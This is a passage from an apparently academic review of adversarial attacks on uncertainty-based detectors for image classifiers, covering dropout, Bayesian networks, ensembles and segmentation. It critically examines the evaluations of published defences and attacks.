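On MNIST the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, and Carlini and Wagner thought the changes were almost visible to people. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still imperceptible. Picture size and contrast explain much of this difference in visibility. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, a distortion of 3.68 alters each of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels by about 13% of the range. A distortion of 1.1 alters each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by about 2%. Small changes are also harder to see in a busy photograph than in a digit on a black background.

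The defence therefore worked in the sense that it forced the attacker to change the image more. But on CIFAR-10 the original change was so small that, even after a fivefold increase, a person comparing the two pictures would still have seen no difference.

Carlini and Wagner also tested a limited-knowledge attacker, who had to generate the adversarial images on a substitute dropout network. On MNIST, 90% of them transferred. Raising the mean distortion by another 15%, to 4.23, increased this to 98%. Transfer is easy here because the attacker already had to find a change that works on networks with different units missing, and a separately trained network is a further variation of the same kind.

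Carlini and Wagner counted the high transfer rate in the defence's favour, because it means that an attacker who knows every parameter has to work nearly as hard as one who knows none. They found that transferable adversarial images on CIFAR-10 need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase. The defence was the only one of the ten that they described as not completely broken, and they considered randomness the most promising direction for later work.

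That judgement is reasonable as a comparison with the other nine, but it does not make the detector usable on CIFAR-10, where an attacker who knows the detector could evade it almost every time with a change nobody can see.

### Asking for less uncertainty than the original

A threshold shared by all pictures leaves the attacker some slack, because most clean pictures score far below it. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, set a stricter condition. They looked for the smallest change that makes the model confident of the wrong class and no more uncertain than it was about the original:

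$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{conf}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad U(x+\delta) \le U(x)$$

A picture that meets the second condition passes any upper threshold that the original passed, so the attacker doesn't need to know *τ*.

The same four researchers had been more optimistic a year earlier. In *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017), they found that uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many settings, even without tuning. The attacks in that paper did not have to satisfy a constraint on uncertainty.

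For the 2018 attack, Grosse and colleagues used Gaussian process classifiers. These models put a probability distribution over possible decision functions instead of using layers of weights. They base each prediction on how similar the input is to the training examples, so their uncertainty changes smoothly with the input. The researchers expected the attack to be hard to compute directly on a Bayesian neural network, whose uncertainty is much more jagged, so they computed it on the Gaussian process classifier and transferred the results.

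The experiments covered five two-class tasks: one on spam e-mails, two on pairs of MNIST digits, and two on pairs of Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. The attack always succeeded on the Gaussian process, though its confidence often ended at about 0.948, just below the required level.

The uncertainty condition made little difference to how much the attacker had to change the input. When Grosse and colleagues removed it and asked only for high confidence, the average size of the change fell from 0.030 to 0.029 on the digits 3 and 8 and stayed at 0.053 on the digits 1 and 9. On spam the condition had a larger effect, raising the average from 0.006 to 0.008. Asking for a confident wrong answer already achieved most of the reduction in uncertainty, as one would expect for a two-class model when the input is well past the decision boundary.

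The pictures then fooled other models. Bayesian neural networks misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty, and their uncertainty was sometimes higher on the pictures they classified correctly. For comparison, Grosse and colleagues transferred Carlini-Wagner pictures made on an ordinary network, and uncertainty on those was mostly low for correct answers and high for wrong ones, as a defender would hope.

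This comparison overstates the effect of the uncertainty condition. Grosse and colleagues set *κ* to 0.7 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and in a two-class network a lead of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.67, whereas their own attack had to reach 0.95. The difference in transferred uncertainty could come largely from this difference in confidence. To separate the effect of confidence from that of the uncertainty condition, they would have needed to run the Carlini-Wagner attack with *κ* at about 2.9, which corresponds to 0.95.

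They concluded that confidence and uncertainty cannot serve as a defence. The evidence is strong for Gaussian processes, where the attack never failed, but weaker for Bayesian neural networks. For these, the researchers showed distributions of uncertainty instead of detection rates, trained the substitute on only 750 examples, and tested only two-class tasks, where all models that misclassify an input give the same wrong answer.

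### When an attack fails

Carlini and Wagner attacked the dropout detector twice, with the same knowledge of it and the same optimiser but a different loss function. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector catches 60% of attacks by someone who knows everything about it, which would have looked like evidence of security.

Defenders usually test their own defences against adaptive attacks, and they have less reason than an attacker to keep trying after an attack fails. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one with well-known techniques. They concluded that researchers had the tools to test their defences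 but used them badly.

One frequent fault was a loss function that didn't represent the attacker's goal. For instance, Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for their noise-based detector on CIFAR-10 and tested it with an adaptive attack. The attack used PGD while averaging over many noise samples, which made its images stable under noise. But PGD also kept raising the confidence, and the detector also reacts to abnormally high confidence. A perfect optimiser would have done no better, because the detector flags the image that best satisfies that objective.

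A weighted penalty can have the same fault. Suppose an untargeted attack maximises *L* − *U*, the loss minus the uncertainty score. A picture with a loss of 6.9 and a score of 0.1 gets 6.8, while one with a loss of 2.3 and a score of 0.01 gets 2.29. The first picture has the higher total, but if the detector's threshold is 0.02, only the second evades it.

In other cases the objective is right but the gradients are useless. k-Winners Take All, another of the thirteen defences though not a detector, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version also trained on attacked pictures. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each picture, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Dropout scores computed from a few passes are also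 noisy, so an attack that uses too few samples can fail for a similar reason.

Raising the attack's budget can expose many of these failures, because with a large enough budget the attack should succeed on every picture. One of the thirteen defences reportedly kept some of its accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any digit uniformly grey. This suggested that the attack was faulty. The check is more direct for a detector, because an attacker with an unlimited budget could submit a clean picture of another class, which the detector accepts about 95% or 99% of the time, depending on its threshold. If an attack succeeds less often than that at very large budgets, its results at small budgets are weak evidence about the detector.

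Trying several objectives also helps if the evaluation keeps the best result for each picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and combining them this way. Suppose attacks with one value of *λ* evade the detector on half the pictures, and attacks with another value evade it on the other half. Reporting only the better value gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both on each picture always succeeds.

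### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds large gaps between attackers who know the detector and those who don't. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked four standard detectors, targeting each one's own score, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. One detector used the network's highest class probability, the closest of the four to single-model entropy. Another used energy, a confidence measure computed from all the logits. The third measured how far a picture's internal features lie from those of clean pictures, and the fourth looked for unusual activations. The paper also tested its own defence, a second network that checks the first network's answer and was trained on attacks against itself. The table gives the share of misclassified pictures that each detector accepted when set to a false positive rate of about 5%.

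| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Feature distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Second network | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The result for the highest class probability was predictable because each attack aimed at a particular wrong class. Once a picture crossed the boundary, raising that class's probability both secured the wrong answer and helped the picture pass the detector, so the constraint added almost no difficulty for the attacker. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.027, which means the detector nearly always scored attacked pictures as safer than clean ones. A reversed test that flagged high probabilities would have caught most of them, but an attacker could have avoided it with a hinge that stopped raising the probability at a typical clean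 value.

The second network did much better, although it still accepted more than half of the attacks. Three L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 had almost the same acceptance rates, between 57.1% and 57.5%, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far took as a sign that the defence generalises. The agreement is limited evidence of that, because all three attacks followed gradients of the classifier and the detector together, though one started from pictures made by AutoAttack. If their objectives shared a weakness, all three rates would be off in the same way. A Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 budget of 3.0 got past the second network 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. That budget is larger, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 length of only about 1.7, so the difference in acceptance rates doesn't show which attack is stronger.

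Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, reported stronger resistance from a detector that examines pictures in batches. It compares each incoming batch with a set of clean pictures and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain, with a false alarm rate of 5%. One of its two statistics measures how widely the network's features for the batch are spread, and the other measures how those features react to random noise. Zhou and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network using a version of PGD that raises the loss while lowering the detector's statistic, with a budget of 4/255.

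With batches of ten attacked pictures, the spread statistic alone detected every batch from ordinary PGD but only 18.6% of those from the adaptive version. The noise statistic's detection rate fell from 48.6% to 38.8%. The combined test's rate fell only from 100% to 81.8%, and with batches of 20 it was still 99.8%.

Combining the statistics may make them harder to suppress, because a change that lowers one can leave the other high. Pooling pictures also helps, since small differences that mean nothing in one picture add up across a batch. Still, an attack could reduce either statistic's detection rate to below 40% but the combination's only to about 80%, which is odd. A fixed balance between the loss and the statistic could produce the same pattern if the attack kept raising the loss after the network was wrong. Running the selective attack, or a hinge on each statistic separately, would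 help distinguish these explanations.

An attacker could also attack only some of the pictures in a batch. When 40 of the 50 pictures were clean, the combined test detected only 35% of batches, even though the attacked pictures came from ordinary PGD. The spread statistic alone detected 77.8%, but it was the statistic that the adaptive attack suppressed most easily.

An attack designed for one detector can also work against others. *SpaNN* (2025) studies conspicuous adversarial patches placed in pictures for an object detector, and it includes an adaptive attack against its own defence. Although this attack was not optimised against two rival defences, it reduced their detection rates well below what their designers had reported from their own adaptive tests.

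## Whether better Bayesian inference restores the signal

Many of the detectors that failed relied on Monte Carlo dropout, which only roughly approximates the posterior, the probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data. Ideal Bayesian uncertainty would come from the posterior itself. Smith and Gal had already blamed dropout for the holes in their map of MNIST, where a network was confident about meaningless shapes. A defender can therefore argue that the attacks exploit the approximation, and that a network with a more accurate posterior would still be unsure about attacked pictures.

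### An ideal model with no adversarial examples

The same two researchers, Gal and Smith (2018), turned this reply into a theorem in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about its class. The input may be a slightly altered picture that the model assigns to a new class, or a "garbage" picture unlike any training data. A wrong answer with low confidence doesn't count, because the model could reject it, so the theorem is about detection as much as accuracy.

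They consider two classes and call a prediction confident if one class gets a probability above 1 − *γ*, where *γ* might be 0.1. An idealised model has to meet two conditions:

- It classifies every training picture correctly with probability 1, and its prediction stays the same under every transformation that preserves the true class. If a digit shifted sideways is still the same digit, the model's prediction for it must not change.
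- Around each training picture, and each transformed copy of one, there is a ball in which the model stays confident. Everywhere outside these balls, the mutual information exceeds the entropy of a prediction split *γ* to 1 − *γ*, which is 0.325 nats for *γ* = 0.1.

The balls exist because the model's output changes continuously with the picture. Inside a ball, the model confidently predicts the class of the training picture at its centre, so no picture there is adversarial. Outside the balls, mutual information is above 0.325 nats, so total entropy must be too, because it can't be lower than mutual information. Neither class then gets a probability above 0.9, so the model isn't confident there.

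The proof relies mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion because it requires the model to be uncertain everywhere except near known examples. The proof also assumes that every picture in a ball belongs to the same class as the one at the centre. Gal and Smith say they haven't shown that any such model exists.

They illustrate the conditions with two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one for each class. Rotating a point doesn't change its class, so a network whose predictions ignore rotation needs only one training point from each sphere. A non-Bayesian network with this property would classify both spheres correctly but might be confident about points that lie on neither. A Bayesian network without it would be unsure about those points, but also about most points on the spheres, so it would reject nearly every legitimate input. A model needs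 both the rotation property and Bayesian uncertainty to reject points off the spheres and still accept legitimate inputs.

### Where real networks fall short

Nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the class of a photograph. Gal and Smith argue that convolutional networks capture enough of them in practice, because these networks have low error and low uncertainty on new pictures from the same source. They consider the main difficulty to be the second condition, that uncertainty must rise quickly as pictures become less like the training data, because with dropout it often doesn't.

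More accurate inference might not meet this condition. The posterior covers only the functions that the architecture and the prior allow. If all the plausible functions make the same prediction for an input far from the training data, even the exact posterior will have low uncertainty there. Gal and Smith acknowledge this for Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty may rise too slowly or not at all, depending on how the model measures similarity between inputs.

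They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to get closer to the ideal. This method draws settings of the weights by simulating the motion of a particle through the space of all settings. If it runs long enough, its samples follow the true posterior, so researchers treat it as the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks. On MNIST, the mutual information computed from its samples had none of the holes that dropout left.

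Gal and Smith also attacked such a network with the momentum iterative method. They used synthetic pictures of the digits 0, 1 and 4 so that they could calculate how probable each picture was. The table compares the attack with random noise of the same size.

| Network | Budget | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
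| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

For the ordinary network, entropy was high at the smaller budget, where the attack had changed about half the labels, and close to zero at the larger budget, where it had changed nearly all of them. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, entropy kept rising, as a detector would need. But the attack did only slightly more damage than noise, which could mean either that the network was robust or that the attack was weak. Each step of the attack followed the gradient of a single network newly drawn from the posterior, and the attack was not designed to lower the uncertainty.

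Since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large networks, Gal and Smith tried combining several dropout networks, which takes less computation. On photographs of cats and dogs, a combination of five raised the AUROC of mutual information from 0.63 to 0.77. They followed the procedure of their earlier cats-and-dogs test, whose code contained errors that inflated the results, so these figures may be inflated too.

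### Attacks that failed because of errors

Another argument for Bayesian networks is that averaging over the posterior can cancel the gradients that attacks follow. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) consider networks that fit the data perfectly everywhere on the data manifold. The loss of such a network doesn't change along the manifold, so its gradient can only point off the manifold. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, every such network has a counterpart that fits equally well but has the opposite gradient. The average gradient is therefore zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow, even if each network is vulnerable by itself.

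The argument implies only that gradients taken at clean images won't lead to adversarial examples, which may still exist. It holds only in the limit, but experiments seemed to confirm it for networks of ordinary size. On MNIST, a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reportedly kept 96.0% accuracy under FGSM and 97.0% under 40 steps of PGD. The higher accuracy under PGD should have raised suspicion, because PGD normally does more damage than FGSM's single step.

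Feng and colleagues examined the code, corrected the attacks and reran them at a budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 11.6% under FGSM and 2.19% under PGD. A second Bayesian method's accuracy under PGD fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.07%. They accept the theory about the infinite limit but conclude that it doesn't explain the reported robustness.

The original attacks had failed for numerical reasons. The networks' logits were so large that the computed gradient was zero for many pictures, and the code also applied softmax twice. Feng and colleagues scaled down the logits while computing the attack, then tested the resulting pictures on the unscaled networks.

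The code also averaged the wrong quantity. If network *m* gives the true class a probability of *p*ₘ, the attacker should raise the loss of the average prediction,

$$-\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big)$$

but the code averaged the gradients of the separate losses, −ln *p*ₘ. Suppose there are two networks and two classes, and the networks give the true class 0.98 and 0.001. The attack has already fooled the second network and now needs to change the first. The slope of each separate loss with respect to the wrong class's logit lead is 1 − *p*ₘ, so the second network gets about 50 times the push of the first. With the loss of the average prediction, the slopes are about 0.020 for the first network and 0.001 for the second, and the first gets about 20 times the push.

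Feng and colleagues found a related mistake in the evaluation of a training method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make Bayesian networks more robust. The attack followed the gradient of one randomly drawn network, and its step size was thousands of times larger than the budget. Correcting both problems lowered accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.16 from 11.4% to 4.2%.

From these cases they drew up rules for testing Bayesian networks:

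- attack the loss of the average prediction;
- check that the attack software doesn't apply softmax a second time;
- fix the normalisation layers, but leave dropout and other sources of randomness on;
- monitor the gradients, which should never vanish when the attack targets accuracy;
- increase the budget to see whether the attack eventually succeeds, and if it doesn't, attack one network from the posterior or a few fixed ones;
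- try AutoAttack if PGD fails;
- target every part of the system that matters, including its uncertainty estimate.

The averaging rule depends on the loss, and Feng and colleagues state it with confidence only for convex losses such as the usual one. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on dropout did add up separate losses, but their loss does not push a network any further once the attack has fooled it by the margin *κ*.

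### Four methods of inference under attack

Feng and colleagues then ran their own experiments with four ways of approximating the posterior: dropout, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and two kinds of variational inference. Variational inference finds the best match to the posterior within a family of simpler distributions. The parameter-space kind fits a separate bell curve to each weight, while the function-space kind, then the state of the art for uncertainty estimates, fits the distribution of the functions that the networks compute.

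They used L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The networks had four layers for the first two datasets, and were much larger ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. The attacker knew all the parameters and averaged over 10 networks sampled from the posterior at each step, while the defender averaged over 100 to make a prediction.

None of the methods kept the networks accurate under attack. After 40 steps of PGD, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.3% to 0.6%, and an ordinary network's fell to 1.1%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the Bayesian and ordinary ResNets fell to between 4% and 6%.

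For detection, half of each test set was clean and half was adversarial. Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy, as in their rerun of the cats-and-dogs test, and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If *A*(*r*) is the accuracy after removing the *r*% of pictures with the highest total uncertainty, the average selective accuracy is

$$\mathrm{ASA} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{r=0}^{99} A(r)$$

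Suppose the network classifies every clean picture correctly and every adversarial one incorrectly. *A*(0) is then 50%. A perfect detector removes all the adversarial pictures first, so accuracy reaches 100% halfway through, while a fully reversed detector removes all the clean ones first, so accuracy falls to zero. Feng and colleagues give reference points of 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for random removal and 12.5% for a fully reversed detector.

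The two outer values are not quite right because they assume that accuracy changes in a straight line. If a perfect detector removes 25 of 100 pictures, 50 of the remaining 75 are clean, so accuracy is 66.7%, not the 75% that a straight line gives. The true curve gives about 84.7% for a perfect detector and 15.3% for a fully reversed one. Some detectors were therefore closer to complete reversal than they appear on the published scale.

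To target the detector directly, they used a two-stage attack called PGD+. The first 40 steps raise the loss, and the next 40 lower total uncertainty, starting from the picture the first stage produced and staying within the original budget. The attack uses the network's own prediction on the clean picture as the label, so the attacker doesn't need the true class. It worked better than 80 steps of PGD aimed at accuracy alone, and better than an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals. These are the average selective accuracies:

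| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Parameter-space inference | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
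| FashionMNIST | Parameter-space inference | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space inference | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Parameter-space inference | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space inference | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Uncertainty was still useful against FGSM, but part of those scores comes from attacks that failed. The function-space network classified 42% of the FGSM images on MNIST correctly, which is why its score could exceed the supposed maximum of 87.5%.

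PGD targeted only accuracy, but it reversed 10 of the 11 detectors, so they would have rejected mostly clean pictures. An attacker could have evaded these detectors without knowing about them. The second stage usually weakened detection further, but the score for dropout on MNIST rose slightly. That stage lowers uncertainty without checking the predicted class, so it may have moved some pictures back to the correct class.

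### What Hamiltonian Monte Carlo preserved

Better inference seems to preserve some of the signal, although Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods fail. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above chance on MNIST under both iterative attacks. On FashionMNIST it fell below chance, but under the two-stage attack it still scored at least 12 points higher than any other method.

A score of 60.2 is still poor for a security measure. Like the AUROC, the average includes thresholds that nobody would use, so it doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a false positive rate of 1%. A stronger attack might also lower the score. Feng and colleagues found that 10 sampled networks per step were enough to break accuracy, and they saw no need for more. But fooling the average prediction of 100 networks is easier than making them all confident in the same wrong class. If samples from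 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo differ more from one another than dropout passes do, 10 may be too few to represent the rest.

The experiments can't show what the exact posterior would do either. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The MNIST setup that Feng and colleagues describe used 10,000 training pictures, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, so the chain may not have moved far from its starting point. That description may not match the run used in the detection test, since the setup reached about 96% accuracy and the network in the test reached 99.3%.

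Network size is a more serious obstacle. Feng and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with about 100,000 parameters, and they say that larger ones would have required a supercomputer. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so they ran no such test on CIFAR-10. They leave open how robust a larger network would be.

Among the methods that scale, better inference didn't reliably improve detection. Feng and colleagues suggest that function-space inference is more robust than the two older methods on ResNet-18s, but its advantage on CIFAR-10 under the two-stage attack was less than half a point. On MNIST, with the smaller network, it scored almost 10 points below dropout.

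### Pictures from another dataset

If Gal and Smith's second condition held, a network could not be confident about a picture unlike its training data. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing MNIST digits with an equal number of FashionMNIST clothing pictures, FashionMNIST pictures with MNIST digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs with SVHN house numbers. A network trained on the first dataset in each pair has no correct answer for pictures from the second, so a good detector should remove those before any others.

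Without an attack, the detectors were good at removing the foreign pictures first. Average selective accuracy was about 84% on MNIST, close to the true maximum of 84.7%, and between 75% and 81% on the other two datasets. Feng and colleagues then altered only the foreign pictures, using PGD to lower the networks' uncertainty about them. On CIFAR-10 the score fell to between 15.2% and 15.3% for every method, which means the detectors removed almost all the genuine CIFAR-10 pictures before the altered house numbers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again did best, but its scores of 47.2% on MNIST and 45.1% on FashionMNIST were slightly worse than random removal would give.

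To a person, a house number changed by 8/255 still looks nothing like the training photographs of frogs or lorries. Yet the networks were more certain about the altered house numbers than about the photographs they had learned to classify. The original argument for uncertainty-based detection assumes that models disagree more about inputs farther from the training data. This result contradicts that assumption, so it undermines the argument more directly than the attacks on digits do.

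*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* reports a similar effect with a much smaller perturbation. The experiment used a variational network with two hidden layers of 10 units each, trained on MNIST digits, and compared its entropy on digits with its entropy on pictures of the letters A to J. An L2 change of 0.5, which is less than 2% of the range for each pixel if spread evenly, nearly erased the difference.

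### Bayesian networks in 2025

Later work has mostly confirmed that Bayesian averaging alone doesn't protect a network. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, 50 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 2 reduced the accuracy of an undefended variational network on MNIST from 96% to 6%. The average loss on the attacked digits was 16.3, which corresponds to a typical true-class probability below one in ten million. Virtually every sampled network must therefore have given the correct class almost no probability.

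The same network kept 53% accuracy against the paper's version of the two-stage attack, but this doesn't show that the network resists the attack. The second stage of that version raises entropy on the digits instead of lowering it, which probably moved many of them back towards the decision boundary or across it. The first stage also had only half as many steps as the full PGD attack.

*Evasion Attacks* also includes a network small enough to sample accurately. It has three hidden units and predicts a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements. The researchers sampled its weights with NUTS, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that automatically sets the length of each simulated trajectory. An L2 change of 0.7 to one wine's measurements raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9, so careful sampling didn't protect the prediction. But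 the attack also increased the variance, by design, so a detector that flags high uncertainty might have caught it.

*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) found that dropout uncertainty on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, was stable for clean pictures and rose sharply under FGSM, BIM and PGD. It recommends using this rise to flag suspicious inputs. The finding conflicts with Feng and colleagues' dropout results under PGD. Differences in the data, the networks or the strength of the attacks could explain the conflict. None of the three attacks is designed to lower uncertainty.

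## Attacks that change the uncertainty and leave the answer alone

The attacks described so far had to make the network give wrong answers, and some also had to keep its uncertainty score normal. An attacker can also do damage without changing any answers. Networks already make mistakes, and a detector relies on the uncertainty score to separate those mistakes from correct answers. Lowering the score on a picture the network already misclassifies gets the mistake past the detector, and raising it on a correctly classified picture causes a false alarm.

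### One objective, two directions

Ledda and colleagues describe both attacks with a single objective:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\ \gamma\, U(x+\delta), \qquad \gamma \in \{1, -1\}$$

In an over-confidence attack (*γ* = 1), the attacker searches for the lowest uncertainty within the budget, and in an under-confidence attack (*γ* = −1), for the highest. The formula doesn't include the true class, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. An attacker who wants to keep the network's answer the same adds the constraint *C*(*x* + *δ*) = *C*(*x*).

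An over-confidence attack damages a system's integrity, because people trust outputs that they should have checked. For example, police who use software to count people in surveillance video would normally disregard a count with high uncertainty, such as one from badly lit footage. If an attacker has lowered the reported uncertainty, they may believe a count that is far too low. An under-confidence attack damages availability. A doctor who takes extra care over tumour outlines reported as uncertain would waste time on outlines that were fine.

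Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) define a picture's uncertainty span as the range of scores an attacker can reach from it. They report in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that training on attacked pictures narrows this span. If the span crosses the threshold *τ*, the attacker can choose whether the detector flags the picture.

### Two ways to lower the score

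In their 2023 experiments, Ledda and colleagues tested only over-confidence attacks. One of these, the minimum variance attack, directly minimises the variance of the sampled predictions. They used the logarithm of the variance because it worked better. The logarithm probably helps because its gradient stays usable while the variance falls by several orders of magnitude. This kind of change in scale had caused Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout to fail.

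The stabilising attack doesn't use the variance at all. It raises the average probability of the class *c* that the model currently predicts:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\ -\ln \bar p_c(x+\delta)$$

The average can approach 1 only if every sampled prediction does, so variance and entropy both fall. An auto-target attack, run for comparison, uses the same formula but sets *c* to the most likely wrong class.

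They attacked ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Some networks were trained with dropout, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and others had it added after training. They also tested ensembles of five networks. Each attack took 150 PGD steps, with 30 sampled predictions per step. They then measured the dropout networks' uncertainty with 100 new samples.

The stabilising attack lowered both variance and entropy more than the minimum variance attack. Minimising variance only makes the predictions agree, and they can agree on an uncertain answer. Neither attack reduced the networks' accuracy.

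At a perturbation size of 8/255, the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to about 10⁻⁶ and that of built-in dropout to about 10⁻⁴, although the two had started at similar levels. The variance can't exceed about 10⁻⁶ if every network gives the same class a probability of at least 0.9993, or about 10⁻⁴ if that probability is at least 0.993.

This result surprised Ledda and colleagues because ensembles have a good reputation for accuracy. A likely reason is that the attacker can tune the picture to the same five networks that the defender will run, whereas dropout draws a new selection of units on each run. Ledda and colleagues expected larger ensembles to resist better but need more computation. Both variances are far below the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST, so a detector with a similar threshold would accept the pictures in both cases.

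### Why it is easier to keep the class

When the attack pushed the image toward a wrong class, the variance rose and then fell, because the image had to cross the decision boundary, where the sampled predictions disagree most. An attack that strengthens the current class moves the image away from the boundary from the start, so it avoids the rise.

Suppose an attacker wants a two-class network to give one class a probability of 0.999, which takes a logit lead of 6.9. If the network's current class already leads by 2.2, the attack must change the logit difference by 4.7 to strengthen that class, or by 9.1 to switch classes, because switching must first remove the existing lead. The gap between the two changes is always twice the original lead, so it is smallest for pictures that the network was unsure about. With an original lead of 0.5, the changes are 6.4 and 7.4. These pictures matter most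 to an over-confidence attacker, since the detector would have accepted the others anyway.

The initial rise also depends on which picture the attack keeps. PGD produces a new picture at every step, and an ordinary attack saves one that the network misclassifies. When Ledda and colleagues instead saved the picture with the lowest uncertainty, the rise disappeared. As the budget grew, the auto-target attack came closer to the stabilising attack, but in some cases, such as dropout added after training, a gap remained at 8/255.

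### Unfamiliar pictures

Lowering uncertainty does little harm on CIFAR-10 alone, because the networks classify most of its pictures correctly. Ledda and colleagues therefore mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never learned, and attacked only the CIFAR-100 pictures. They then rejected the most uncertain pictures first and measured accuracy on the rest. With a perfect detector, only CIFAR-10 pictures would remain after 60% of the mixture was rejected. If the attack fully reversed the uncertainty ranking, every CIFAR-10 picture would be among the first 40% rejected.

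Without an attack, dropout and ensembles were reasonably good at rejecting unfamiliar pictures. They did worse as the attack budget grew, and under strong attacks they rejected the familiar pictures first. Built-in dropout held up better against the minimum variance attack than against the stabilising attack.

They also attacked deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which runs a single network once. DUQ learns a centre for each class in the network's feature space, assigns a picture to the nearest centre, and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty score. An attacker can lower the score by moving the picture's features closer to the nearest centre. An attacker who wants an error can instead move them towards the centre of a wrong class, which both changes the answer and lowers the uncertainty.

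Small changes to the unfamiliar pictures quickly degraded DUQ's scores, but accuracy did not fall to zero at larger budgets. Ledda and colleagues suggested that unfamiliar pictures might start too far from any centre for the attack to bring them very close. Another possible explanation is that the attack on DUQ took only 10 steps of 0.001. Unless it started from a random point, it could change a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, so budgets above that would have made no difference.

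### Uncertain edges

In semantic segmentation, uncertainty is usually high along the edges of objects. Ledda and colleagues attacked a segmentation network with dropout added after training, using Pascal VOC images and a budget of 2/255. The minimum variance attack reduced uncertainty over most of the picture but was less effective at the edges. They suspected this was because the network has to switch abruptly from one class to another there.

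They got around this with a different attack, which removed the edges by pushing every pixel towards the most common class in the prediction, usually "background". This reduced both variance and entropy across the whole picture. Choosing the most common class minimizes the number of pixels that must change. But this attack also changes the answer, because objects disappear from the network's output. An attack that pushed pixels towards a wrong label changed a large area too, but did not reduce uncertainty as much. Ledda and colleagues illustrated these results with two example pictures, so the evidence is weaker than that from the classification tests.

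### Making mistakes look safer than correct answers

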